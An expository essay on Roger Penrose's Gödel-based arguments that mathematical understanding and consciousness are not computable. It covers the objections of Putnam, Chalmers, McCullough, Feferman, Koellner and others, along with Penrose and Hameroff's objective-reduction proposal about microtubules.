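# Roger Penrose's argument that understanding and consciousness are not computable

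## Penrose's claim and his first argument from Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford, shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes. In two books for general readers, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human understanding is not the running of a program and that no computer could reproduce it. He restated the argument in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* (2012). He holds that the incompleteness theorems, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, make it very likely that mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. Because he thinks genuine understanding requires awareness, he attributes this noncomputable ability to consciousness. He also holds that conscious brains obey the same physical laws as everything else. Since the known laws seem to be essentially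 computable, he concludes that an undiscovered, noncomputable law must be at work in the brain. Penrose expects to find it in the physics that connects quantum mechanics and gravity, and he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff based their theory of the brain, Orch-OR, on that expectation.

Penrose has other reasons for wanting new physics, but he bases the requirement that it be non-computable on two logical arguments. The first changed his own mind. Penrose (1996) recalled holding something close to the "strong AI" view until a Cambridge lecture course on logic in 1952–53. The second dates from 1994 and starts from the supposition "I am F", where F is a system of mathematical reasoning.

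### Computations that never stop

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite list of exact instructions and has unlimited memory and time. A process is computable if a Turing machine can carry it out.

A computation may halt or run for ever. For example, a program might take a number n and check 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number that is not the sum of n squares (0 counts as a square). Given n = 3, the program halts at 7, because no three squares add up to 7. Given n = 4, it runs for ever, because every natural number is the sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770. Nobody could learn this by watching the program run, since however many numbers it had checked, the next might make it halt. A statement that a particular computation never halts is called a Π1-sentence. Lagrange's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem are both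 Π1-sentences.

A formal system F is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every proof made with them. One such system, Peano arithmetic (PA), has the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus induction. Another, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), is far stronger and covers nearly all ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

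For most of Penrose's purposes, F need only be sound for Π1-sentences, which for any system with basic arithmetic is equivalent to being consistent. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, credits this observation to David Hilbert. Suppose F proved that a computation never halts, when in fact it halts after a million steps. F could also prove that the computation halts by verifying those steps one by one, so it would prove both a statement and its negation.

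### The derivation

Penrose's version of Gödel's theorem uses a diagonal argument that goes back to Alan Turing. We number all the Turing machines that take a single number as input, and write C_q(n) for the q-th machine working on n. We then take A to be any procedure for recognising computations that never halt. We give A a pair of numbers (q, n), and if A halts, we take this to mean that C_q(n) never halts. A could, for instance, run through every possible proof in ZF until it reaches a proof that C_q(n) never halts. It can use any method and need not settle every case, as long as it is sound, meaning that whenever A halts on (q, n), C_q(n) does run for ever.

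1. Consider only the cases where q = n. What A does with (n, n) depends on the single number n.
2. A is itself a computation, so this restricted form of A must be somewhere in the numbered list. Say it is machine number k. Then A working on (n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n), for every n.
3. Set n = k. Now A working on (k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
4. Suppose this computation halted. Then A would have halted on (k, k), and since A is sound, C_k(k) would never halt. But they are one computation, so this is a contradiction. Therefore C_k(k) never halts.
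5. A working on (k, k) therefore never halts either, and A gives no verdict on C_k(k).

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that C_k(k) runs for ever, which A does not establish. One can work out k from the program of A.

The same result holds for formal systems. Let G(F) be the Π1-sentence that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). Yet a mathematician who relies on F to establish truths already relies on its consistency, and so accepts G(F), which F cannot prove.

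Suppose that all the methods mathematicians can use to establish Π1-sentences amounted to one algorithm A, and that mathematicians could know A to be sound. They could then establish that C_k(k) never halts, which A cannot do, so A would not contain all their methods after all. Penrose concludes in *Shadows of the Mind* that mathematicians are not "using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Nine commentators discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose noted in his reply that none of them had disputed this conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers, one of the nine, thought it correct. But the conclusion still allows that mathematicians' methods amount to an unsound algorithm, or to a sound one that nobody can know to be sound.

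The logician Solomon Feferman found many slips in the book's treatment of the theorems. Penrose had used ω-consistency, a property stronger than consistency, and had wrongly taken the statement of it to be a Π1-sentence. He had also written that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample takes F to be PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This F is consistent, because PA cannot refute the extra axiom. But adding G(F), which is true, makes the system inconsistent, because G(F) implies that F is consistent, and therefore that PA, which is part of F, is consistent too. This contradicts the extra axiom. Penrose accepted the corrections and replaced the statement of ω-consistency with G(F) in later printings. Both men agreed that the argument survives the repairs.

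J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, had made a similar argument a generation earlier. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued against Mechanism, the thesis that a Turing machine can capture the powers of the human mind. He framed the argument as a contest in which the mechanist proposes a specific machine and Lucas replies with the Gödel sentence of the matching formal system, which the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, this creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds infinitely many Gödel sentences misses one, because a finite rule generates them and a person can take that rule into account.

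The problem with the argument is the phrase "can see to be true". Gödel's theorem shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. A person does better only by also knowing that F is consistent, and there is no reason to think anyone can tell this for an arbitrary F. Lucas answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, but asserting this is not the same as inspecting some enormous system F and finding it consistent. Penrose adds the missing condition to his conclusion with the phrase "knowably sound". This makes his version harder to refute than Lucas's, but he still has to rule out algorithms that are not knowably sound.

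### Errors and ideal mathematicians

One can escape the conclusion by denying that human mathematics is sound. Step 4 of the derivation fails if A is unsound, and mathematicians do make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which was published in 1879 and stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood exposed its flaw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts this example.

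Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors. He is concerned with the standard by which they judge their attempts, which he thinks they can perceive, given time, even though they often fall short of it. He adds that anyone who calls mathematical reasoning fundamentally unsound is attacking the foundation of the sciences. Lucas had made the related point that people who discover they have contradicted themselves withdraw a claim, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence.

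The philosopher Hilary Putnam answered that programs can withdraw assertions too, and that Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that do. A crude example is a program that asserts, for one computation after another, that the computation never halts. It also runs all these computations side by side and retracts an assertion whenever the corresponding computation halts. The program eventually retracts every false assertion and never retracts a true one, so in the long run exactly the true Π1-sentences remain. No sound procedure of the kind A stands for could produce that collection. This does not contradict Turing's result, because no one can tell at any moment which of the remaining assertions are permanent. The program does not reason as a mathematician does, but it is an ordinary computation whose errors are all correctable.

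Penrose can restrict his argument to the statements that mathematicians regard as "unassailable", meaning proved beyond any prospect of retraction. If a machine permanently marked some of its assertions as unassailable, a program could list them, and the derivation would apply to that list, but only if the marks were never wrong. Competent mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for a decade. McDermott also complained that Penrose never explains what makes a statement unassailable.

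The word "ideal" causes a further difficulty. Penrose allowed that it may seem reasonable to suppose that mathematicians are computational entities striving for an ideal that lies beyond computation, but he asked how such entities could have access to the ideal at all. Putnam thought Penrose had confused the actual mathematician with the idealised one. Discovering what program an actual brain runs would be a feat of empirical science. What ideal mathematics would be like is a question about norms, and it is no problem for physics if no program captures those norms. I think Putnam has the stronger case. The next step in Penrose's argument is about actual brains, but the derivation gives him a conclusion about idealised reasoners, who have endless time and make no lasting mistakes.

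A real mathematician produces only a finite amount of mathematics in a lifetime, and some program could contain all of it as a list. Lucas replied that the issue is what a person could do, which includes many things that never happen. When the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar point, Penrose answered that whoever stocked such a program would first have to know which answers were right. The storage needed to cover every possible line of questioning would also grow exponentially. These are fair replies to the finite-list objection, but they do not answer Putnam's point, which does not depend on how long anyone lives.

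Feferman was uncomfortable instead with the derivation's model, in which a machine is given a statement and searches through possible proofs until it finds one that fits. He called it ridiculous to imagine mathematicians working like that. They find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and only the finished proof can in principle be checked mechanically. He was convinced that computational models of the mind are extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. His description of mathematical practice counts against exhaustive search, which is only one of many ways to program a machine to do mathematics.

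### The program nobody can survey

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) argued that if the only way to avoid Penrose's conclusion were to say that human reasoning is unsound, then no sound formal system could duplicate some parts of our competence in arithmetic. Our unsoundness would also be essential to our seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He found that too strange to believe, so he granted Penrose that human reasoning is sound underneath and looked for the fault elsewhere in the argument.

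Putnam objected that our reasoning might match a sound system whose soundness we cannot establish. He supposed that the program of an idealised mathematician's brain, if printed out, would fill a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We could own a copy and run it on a computer, yet still not understand it well enough to say whether everything it prints is true. By Putnam's reading, Penrose had considered programs simple enough to grasp in a fully conscious way and programs too long for anyone to write down, but not the many programs in between.

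*Shadows of the Mind* contains an argument that bears on this, in which F is a set of axioms and rules of inference. Mathematicians who reason by F would see that each axiom is true. They would also see that each rule is valid, since it is hard to believe that their reasoning depends on rules they regard as "fundamentally dubious". True axioms and valid rules make a system sound, so they would know that F is sound, and the derivation would work.

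Chalmers thought that the whole first argument depends on this passage and that it is among the least convincing in the book. A simulation of a brain, which processes a statement and eventually outputs a yes or a no, does not look like a tidy logical system. Logicians have a general method for turning any program that generates theorems into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. In the extreme case, the only rule is to run the program in the telephone book and write down whatever it prints as a theorem. Someone who studies that rule will find it neither valid nor dubious, because nothing in it is simple enough to judge.

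If we learned by studying the brain that F is the system we run on, and we knew that we are sound, we would know that F is sound. Chalmers answers that the laboratory evidence would be a resource external to F, and that it is consistent with Gödel's theorem for F together with a brain scan to establish more than F alone. There would be a contradiction only if we could identify F as our own system without outside help, and introspection does not reveal this. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had reached much the same view in 1967, suggesting that perhaps we are Turing machines but cannot find out which ones.

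We could still see that our everyday mathematical methods are sound, as Chalmers accepted. The doubt arises when someone has repeatedly added Gödel sentences to a system, past every finite stage, and must judge whether it is safe to continue. At that point, a person might use some rule reliably without being able to verify it.

### Natural selection and Goodstein's theorem

Gödel had not been able to rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched human mathematical insight and was sound, though no human could see that it was sound. Penrose conceded that such an algorithm is logically possible and asked whether it is plausible, so the rest of his first argument relies on probabilities rather than logical refutation.

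His main consideration is evolution. The algorithm would have to give correct answers on matters beyond the reach of ZF, because a mathematician who trusts ZF will also accept G(ZF). Correct opinions about such matters gave our remote ancestors no advantage, so natural selection could not have produced such a sophisticated algorithm in their brains. It could have favoured a general quality of understanding that was useful for many purposes, and Penrose holds that this quality is not computable.

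He illustrates the point with a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. Choose a starting number and write it in base 2, with any exponents in base 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3, and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and carry on in this way. Starting from 3, the sequence is short:

- 3 is 2 + 1. Changing the base gives 3 + 1 = 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3.
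- In base 3 this is a single 3. Changing the base gives 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3.
- In base 4 this is just three units, so changing the base has no effect. Subtracting 1 leaves 2, then 1, then 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for a very long time. The number of steps before it reaches 0 has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, whatever its starting number.

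The proof is easy to follow. It replaces the current base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal (ordinals extend the counting order past the finite numbers). The sequence from 3 becomes ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0. Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 always lowers it. A descending sequence of ordinals cannot go on for ever, so the original sequence must stop, and it can stop only at 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem cannot be proved in PA. Penrose points out that even people with little mathematical knowledge can grasp what the theorem means. He holds that we can readily see its truth through mathematical understanding, even though PA cannot prove it.

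But formal systems stronger than PA can prove Goodstein's theorem. The proof with ordinals can be carried out in ZF, so a computer that lists the theorems of ZF will eventually print Goodstein's theorem. The example therefore shows only that human understanding goes beyond PA, as many machines also do. To show that understanding is beyond every machine, Penrose would need a case in which people establish something that no formal system proves. No single theorem can be such a case, since one can always add it to a system as an axiom.

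Penrose's appeal to evolution seems to me weaker than he makes it sound. On his account, selection produced a general faculty for ordinary purposes, which much later turned out to be useful for reasoning about Goodstein sequences. This is reasonable, but a computable capacity to reason, learn from others and check one's work could have had the same history. Mathematicians did not arrive at the theory of ordinals until the nineteenth century, which is about what one would expect if nobody was born with it. Penrose would say that a computable capacity could not be relied on so far from the conditions that shaped it. He may be right, but this is a hunch about programs, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

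Most specialists have not been persuaded by the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, "there is wide consensus that they fail". The standard objection, which goes back to a 1960 paper by Putnam, is that the arguments require people to be able to see whether any given formal system is consistent, which is highly implausible. The entry also notes that John Searle defended Penrose in part against his critics, and that Crispin Wright endorsed related ideas from the standpoint of intuitionism, a school that ties mathematical truth to proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Lucas's argument as still very controversial. Penrose wrote in 2012 that he found it hard to comprehend why so many people resist what seemed to him a fairly clear implication.

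## Penrose's second argument and the logicians' replies

The main weakness of the first argument is that people might reason by an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. Penrose's second argument, in sections 3.16 and 3.23 of *Shadows of the Mind*, does not depend on anyone recognising the algorithm as sound. Most reviewers overlooked this argument, but Chalmers discussed it at length and thought it much more interesting than the first. Penrose replied that he had meant it as the book's central new argument, but that it was not his "real" Gödelian reason for rejecting a computational account of the mind.

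### "I am F"

The "I" of the argument is an idealised mathematician. "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that the formal system F contains every method of mathematical proof open to humans. The argument has seven steps:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On our supposition this axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
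4. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
5. By reasoning alone, I have now established "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". Since F contains all my methods, F proves this conditional.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
7. Therefore I am not F. Nothing here depended on which system F was, so I am not any formal system.

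In this argument, the owner of Putnam's telephone-book program can judge whether it is sound without reading it. If the program captures the owner's methods of proof, and those methods are sound, then the program is sound too.

One objection is that if brain research told us which system we are, that evidence would come from outside F. Daryl McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, explained that Penrose gets around this by moving to F′, which adds the new information as an axiom and includes everything that follows from it.

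Chalmers stated the argument with a stronger supposition, "I know that I am F". The contradiction then shows only that I cannot know that I am F. This would still trouble a defender of artificial intelligence, because it means that nobody could discover by experiment which system they are. Penrose answered that he needs only "I am F", which a mathematician can suppose without believing. If the argument works in this form, it shows that I am not F, whatever I believe about my brain.

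### A contradiction without computers

McCullough considered the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose unassailably believes it, it is false, and he has a false unassailable belief. So if his unassailable beliefs are all true, he does not hold this one, and the sentence is true. Penrose can follow this reasoning. If he is also certain that his unassailable beliefs are all true, he will conclude that the sentence is true. But then he unassailably believes it, which makes it false. So being certain that his unassailable beliefs are all true leads him to a false one, whether or not his mind is computable.

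Chalmers turned this into a formal derivation, which McCullough had suggested to him and which adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. Take any reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, and let B(A) be the statement that the reasoner believes A. "Assert" here means assert unassailably. Chalmers sets four conditions:

1. If the reasoner can assert A, the reasoner can assert B(A).
2. The reasoner can assert that anyone in their position who believes A, and believes that A implies C, also believes C. In symbols, B(A) and B(A → C) together imply B(C).
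3. The reasoner can assert that B(A) implies B(B(A)).
4. The reasoner can assert "not B(0 = 1)", which amounts to "I am consistent".

Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers yields a sentence D for which the reasoner can prove that D is true exactly when B(D) is false. (Chalmers calls it G.) In effect, D means "I do not believe D". The reasoner can now argue as follows:

- Suppose I believe D. I also believe that D implies "not B(D)", so by condition 2 I believe "not B(D)".
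- By condition 3, I also believe B(D). I therefore believe a contradiction, and so I believe 0 = 1.
- This shows that B(D) implies B(0 = 1). But by condition 4 I can assert "not B(0 = 1)", so I can assert "not B(D)".
- D is equivalent to "not B(D)", so I can assert D. By condition 1 I can then assert B(D), which I have just denied.

Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong premise. When step 6 of the second argument produces a contradiction, Penrose rejects "I am F", but a similar contradiction can be derived without that premise or any formal system. Chalmers granted that one could blame another of the four conditions, but he thought the fault lay with the fourth, that we know we are sound. He wrote that we may well be sound but cannot know it unassailably.

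McCullough drew a more awkward consequence for Penrose. Anyone certain of their own soundness would have to reject every mathematical theory of the mind, including the non-computable one Penrose hopes for. This is because Gödel's theorem also covers many systems that no computer could run. If we add every true statement of arithmetic to ordinary set theory as an axiom, no program can list the axioms, yet the resulting system still cannot prove its own consistency. Now suppose Penrose is right that a non-computable physical theory describes the brain. One could use the mathematics of that theory to define what an idealised brain would find unassailable, construct D, and reach the same contradiction.

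McCullough offered a thought experiment to explain why even a careful thinker could not be certain of being sound. Probes in a subject's brain flash a "yes" or a "no" light according to what the subject believes. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the subject believes that it will not, the "no" light flashes and the belief is false. A subject with only true beliefs can therefore never hold the correct answer, however hard they think.

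### Penrose's restriction to Π1-sentences

Penrose found it hard to accept that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. He thought the contradiction came from letting a reasoner hold beliefs about everything. Similarly, set theorists can reason about sets and sets of sets, but the set of all sets leads to paradox. To avoid the contradiction, he proposed counting only Π1-sentences as assertions.

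His example is an oracle, an imaginary device that asserts a Π1-sentence exactly when that sentence is true, which no Turing machine can do. In its "internal musings" it may think about anything, including the fact that it asserts only truths. Its trust in itself is correct and causes no trouble, because D is not a Π1-sentence in this case and the oracle never has to assert it.

This answer is better than it may look. If the believer were a machine, D would mean that a certain computation never produces a certain output, which is a Π1-sentence. The restriction would then not protect a machine that knew its own program. So machines and oracles do differ, though the difference was not visible in Chalmers's derivation.

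But I do not think the restriction saves the second argument. The oracle's trust in itself remains one of its musings, but step 5 needs F to prove "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". This conditional is not a Π1-sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about everything I am able to prove. If F contains only Π1-sentences, it does not prove the conditional, and F′ can no longer derive G(F′). If F also contains the musings, the restriction is gone and Chalmers's derivation applies again. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reached a similar result by formalising the argument line by line. When he limited its assumptions to sentences of arithmetic, the inferences that F′ is sound and that I know the conditional both failed.

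One could let F′ consist of every Π1-sentence P for which I can establish "if I am F, then P". Penrose does roughly this with the robots in section 3.16, which may think about anything but officially assert only Π1-sentences. G(F′) then has the right form to belong to F′. But to conclude that F′ is sound, I must be certain that all my conditionals "if I am F, then P" are correct, and these are not Π1-sentences. A sound machine could not have this certainty about itself, since it would go through Penrose's steps and falsely conclude that it was not the machine it is. A mechanist who thinks we are sound machines will therefore deny that we have this certainty.

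Penrose can reply only that mathematicians do trust their methods. That is plausible for a method one can state, such as induction, but much less plausible for everything that any human could ever come to regard as proved. In 2003 the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued more generally that the usual ways of restricting truth and knowability either break Penrose's reasoning or bring in assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

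### Gödel's disjunction

Penrose wrote in 1996 that he would like to see a professional logician's commentary on this reasoning. The logicians who took it up have often started from a weaker conclusion that Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. Gödel called a statement absolutely provable if an idealised human mathematician could prove it without being restricted to particular axioms. His disjunction is that either no machine can produce exactly the absolutely provable statements of mathematics, or some mathematical truths are not absolutely provable. Both may be true.

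Koellner (2018) sets out the proof in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly what humans can prove. Everything humans can prove is true, so F is sound. Then G(F) is true but F does not prove it, so humans cannot prove it. They cannot prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought the obstacle to a proof was a family of paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth and provability. If someone could resolve them, he told the logician Hao Wang, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

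The best-known of these paradoxes is the liar, a sentence that means "this sentence is not true". Logicians can avoid it by using a "typed" notion of truth, which applies only to sentences that do not mention truth. Koellner reports that Gödel's disjunction can be rigorously proved in a natural system with typed truth and absolute provability. Earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson imply that this system cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Reinhardt also showed that one can consistently be F, but only without knowing that one is F. Carlson showed that one can consistently know that one is some machine, provided one does not know which. A precise version of Benacerraf's 1967 suggestion is therefore consistent.

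### The second argument in formal dress

Typed truth is too weak for Penrose's second argument, which reasons about the truth and provability of claims that themselves mention provability. Stern identified two harmless-sounding principles that the argument needs: whatever is absolutely provable is true, and whatever one has proved is absolutely provable. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 had shown that these principles contradict each other for a notion of provability that applies to all sentences. Shapiro raised the same objection to Penrose's premises. When Stern added an explicit notion of truth, the principles that the argument requires were still inconsistent. Anything follows from inconsistent premises, so deriving "I am not F" from them does not show that it is true.

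Per Lindström, who examined the argument in 2001 and 2006, remarked that logicians agreed it was inconclusive but that it was less clear exactly why. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) gave the most detailed answer. His system, DTK, extends a theory of truth by Feferman that separates "determinate" sentences from the rest. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the liar sentence is not. In DTK, one can move from a proof of a sentence to the claim that it is true, or that humans can know it, only after showing that the sentence is determinate.

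This blocks the second argument in two places. "I am F" is indeterminate because it is a claim about all sentences, including indeterminate ones. We therefore cannot infer from the supposition "I am F" that the extra axiom of F′ is true (step 3). Nor can we infer from our proof of "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" that this conditional is humanly knowable and so belongs to F (step 5). Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK, but that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of it. The result also holds under stronger principles about absolute provability, and he gave reasons to expect the same from other plausible theories of truth.

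Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan (2022) defend part of Penrose's reasoning in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They read "I am F" as the claim that F and the human mind can prove the same sentences of arithmetic, leaving aside anything outside arithmetic. On this reading the claim is determinate, and both of the blocked steps become legitimate. However, the conclusion is weaker than Penrose's. If some F matches us on all of arithmetic, then we can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that F cannot derive.

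That leaves open the possibility Penrose most wanted to exclude, a machine that equals us in arithmetic. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, add that even if mind and machine differ, the mind need not be the stronger. A machine might derive sentences of arithmetic that no human can prove. They show that in that case we could never know that the machine was consistent.

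A full proof against Mechanism does go through in one theory of truth, called KF. Stern (2018) gave it in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, assuming that any machine equivalent to the mind would use classical logic. Such a machine proves "the liar sentence holds or it does not", because this is a law of classical logic. If the mind proves exactly what the machine proves, and everything the mind proves is true, then this statement is true. In KF, an "or" statement is true only if at least one of its halves is true, but here the truth of either half leads to a contradiction, so the mind is not a machine.

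This proof depends on a peculiarity of KF, in which some laws of classical logic are provable but not true. Even the conclusion, that the mind is not a machine, can be proved in KF but cannot be proved true there. The proof does not use Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and it is not Penrose's argument. In his other paper, Stern judged the reasoning technically sound but unconvincing, and I agree. People who doubt that minds are more than machines would not change their view because of how a theory of truth handles the liar paradox.

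Penrose was not persuaded by his earlier critics. According to Koellner, he defended the second argument again at a Gödel centenary meeting in 2006 and in a chapter published in 2011.

### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

All these discussions assume that a consistent system cannot establish its own consistency. The logician Sergei Artemov challenges this assumption in *Provability of Consistency* (2026). He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that G(PA), the usual consistency sentence for Peano arithmetic (PA), expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency. For Hilbert, PA is consistent if no actual finite derivation ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Artemov represents this as an infinite list of statements of the form "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1", one for each number n.

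PA proves every statement on the list, and Artemov describes a single computable procedure that finds the proofs. The procedure takes a derivation, measures the complexity of its formulas, and uses a definition of truth that works up to that level. It then shows that every line of the derivation is true by that definition and that 0 = 1 is not. PA can prove that the procedure always produces a correct proof. No single definition of truth covers all of arithmetic, so the procedure needs a new one as the formulas become more complex.

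Artemov holds that this refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument, because a machine can verify its own consistency. It does weaken the loose version of that argument, in which machines cannot establish their own reliability. But he agrees that PA cannot prove G(PA). PA can prove that each statement on the list has a proof, but it cannot prove in a single sentence that they are all true. That would require the assumption that whatever PA proves is true.

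A person who trusts PA does draw that conclusion. Artemov separates G(PA) from consistency because PA's axioms also fit structures containing extra, "non-standard" numbers, which one never reaches by counting from 0. But Penrose's mathematicians are talking about the ordinary numbers, and over those G(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

A verified procedure is also weak evidence of consistency on its own. Artemov describes a trivial procedure that checks whether n codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If n does not, the procedure writes out the check as a proof. If n does, the procedure uses the contradiction to prove that n does not, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify this procedure too, and the same method would work for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it by requiring that the formal proof come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and he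 points out that logicians already make similar judgements when they choose a consistency sentence. Both of Penrose's arguments need only a Π1-sentence that a sound system cannot prove, and G(F) is still such a sentence.

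## The physics Penrose proposes for the brain, and the tests of it

Penrose links his logical argument to physics through consciousness. In 2012 he wrote that it would be a misuse of the word "understanding" to apply it to something with no awareness of what it was considering. He therefore looks for the non-computable ingredient in the physics that makes brains aware.

The link between understanding and awareness comes from how we use the word "understanding". The Gödel arguments concern which statements a mathematician can establish, and they would apply equally to a being that established them without being conscious. If the arguments succeeded, they would show that something non-computable happens in mathematicians' brains, but Penrose would need a further argument to show that it is consciousness. The one he gives is that consciousness must do something useful, or natural selection would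 not have favoured it.

Known physics seems to be computable, since a computer can approximate the solutions of Newton's, Maxwell's, Einstein's and Schrödinger's equations as closely as anyone likes. Penrose has some doubts about this, because under one definition of computability for continuous quantities even an ordinary wave equation can have non-computable solutions. But he looks to the collapse of the quantum state for non-computable physics, because he considers it the only big gap in known physics that could matter to the brain.

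### Maudlin's challenge

Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, argued that Gödel's theorem has no implications for physics. Physical theories are tested against the motions of bodies, including fingers on a keyboard. The theorem could count against a theory only if mathematicians made some motion that the theory couldn't account for, but a finite store of prepared answers could match everything Penrose will ever type.

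Maudlin also had an argument that does not depend on stored answers. Suppose a computer simulates every particle in Penrose's brain, using ordinary quantum mechanics. We feed a question about a Turing machine into the simulated auditory nerve and wait for the simulated Penrose to say he is unassailably convinced that the machine never halts. This is an algorithm for recognising computations that never halt, and so a physical version of Putnam's telephone-book program. Nobody would expect Penrose to prove it sound, since it has more lines than his brain has particles. A larger brain would not help him, because simulating it would take a longer program.

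Maudlin argues that Penrose uses "computational" in two senses. A computer can simulate the planets' orbits, though the planets do not perform computations. In the same way, mathematicians might not reason by following an algorithm even though the physics of their brains is computable.

Penrose answered that any finite set of observations fits some contrived theory, so by Maudlin's standard we could never learn about physics from data. That is a good reply about stored answers, but it does not rule out the simulated brain, which Penrose can exclude only with his appeal to evolution or his second argument. His case for non-computable physics is therefore no stronger than those two arguments.

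### Superposition and collapse

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, such as being here and being there. Schrödinger's equation determines how the superposition changes over time, smoothly and with no randomness. Yet when someone measures the particle's position, they find it in one place. The textbook rule is that the state "collapses" at random to one of the alternatives, with probabilities that depend on how much each contributes to the superposition.

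Penrose thinks these two processes contradict each other. A measuring device consists of particles that obey Schrödinger's equation, so it ought to enter a superposition too. Followers of the physicist Hugh Everett accept this and hold that every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality, so they see no need for new physics to explain measurement. Penrose agrees that the equation implies such branches, but he takes this as a sign that the equation fails somewhere.

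Distance alone does not make the equation fail, since experimenters have kept pairs of photons in a shared quantum state over tens of kilometres. Penrose thinks that displaced mass does. According to general relativity, mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once goes with two differently curved space-times. Schrödinger's equation describes change over a single time, and the two space-times do not share one. Penrose treats this mismatch as an uncertainty in the energy of the superposition. An unstable particle with an uncertain energy has a limited lifetime, and he applies the same relation to the superposition:

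τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time before collapse, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. To find it, we subtract one distribution from the other, call the result δρ, and add up the gravitational interaction between every pair of points r and r′:

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

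G is Newton's gravitational constant. More mass, or a wider separation, makes E_G larger and the collapse faster. Some versions of the formula give a value larger by a factor of 8π. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi proposed the same lifetime before Penrose did. Penrose calls the collapse objective reduction (OR) because it needs no observer.

For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, E_G must be 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. This is roughly a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature. In Penrose's proposal, E_G only determines when the collapse happens, and he does not claim that gravity pushes anything around in the brain.

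### What Hameroff added

Penrose had no candidate for where in the brain this could happen. Hameroff, in *Orch OR*, recalls reading *The Emperor's New Mind* and thinking that microtubules "fit the bill perfectly". These are hollow cylinders, 25 nanometres wide, made of a protein called tubulin. They give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity in place, and Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suspected that they do so by acting on microtubules.

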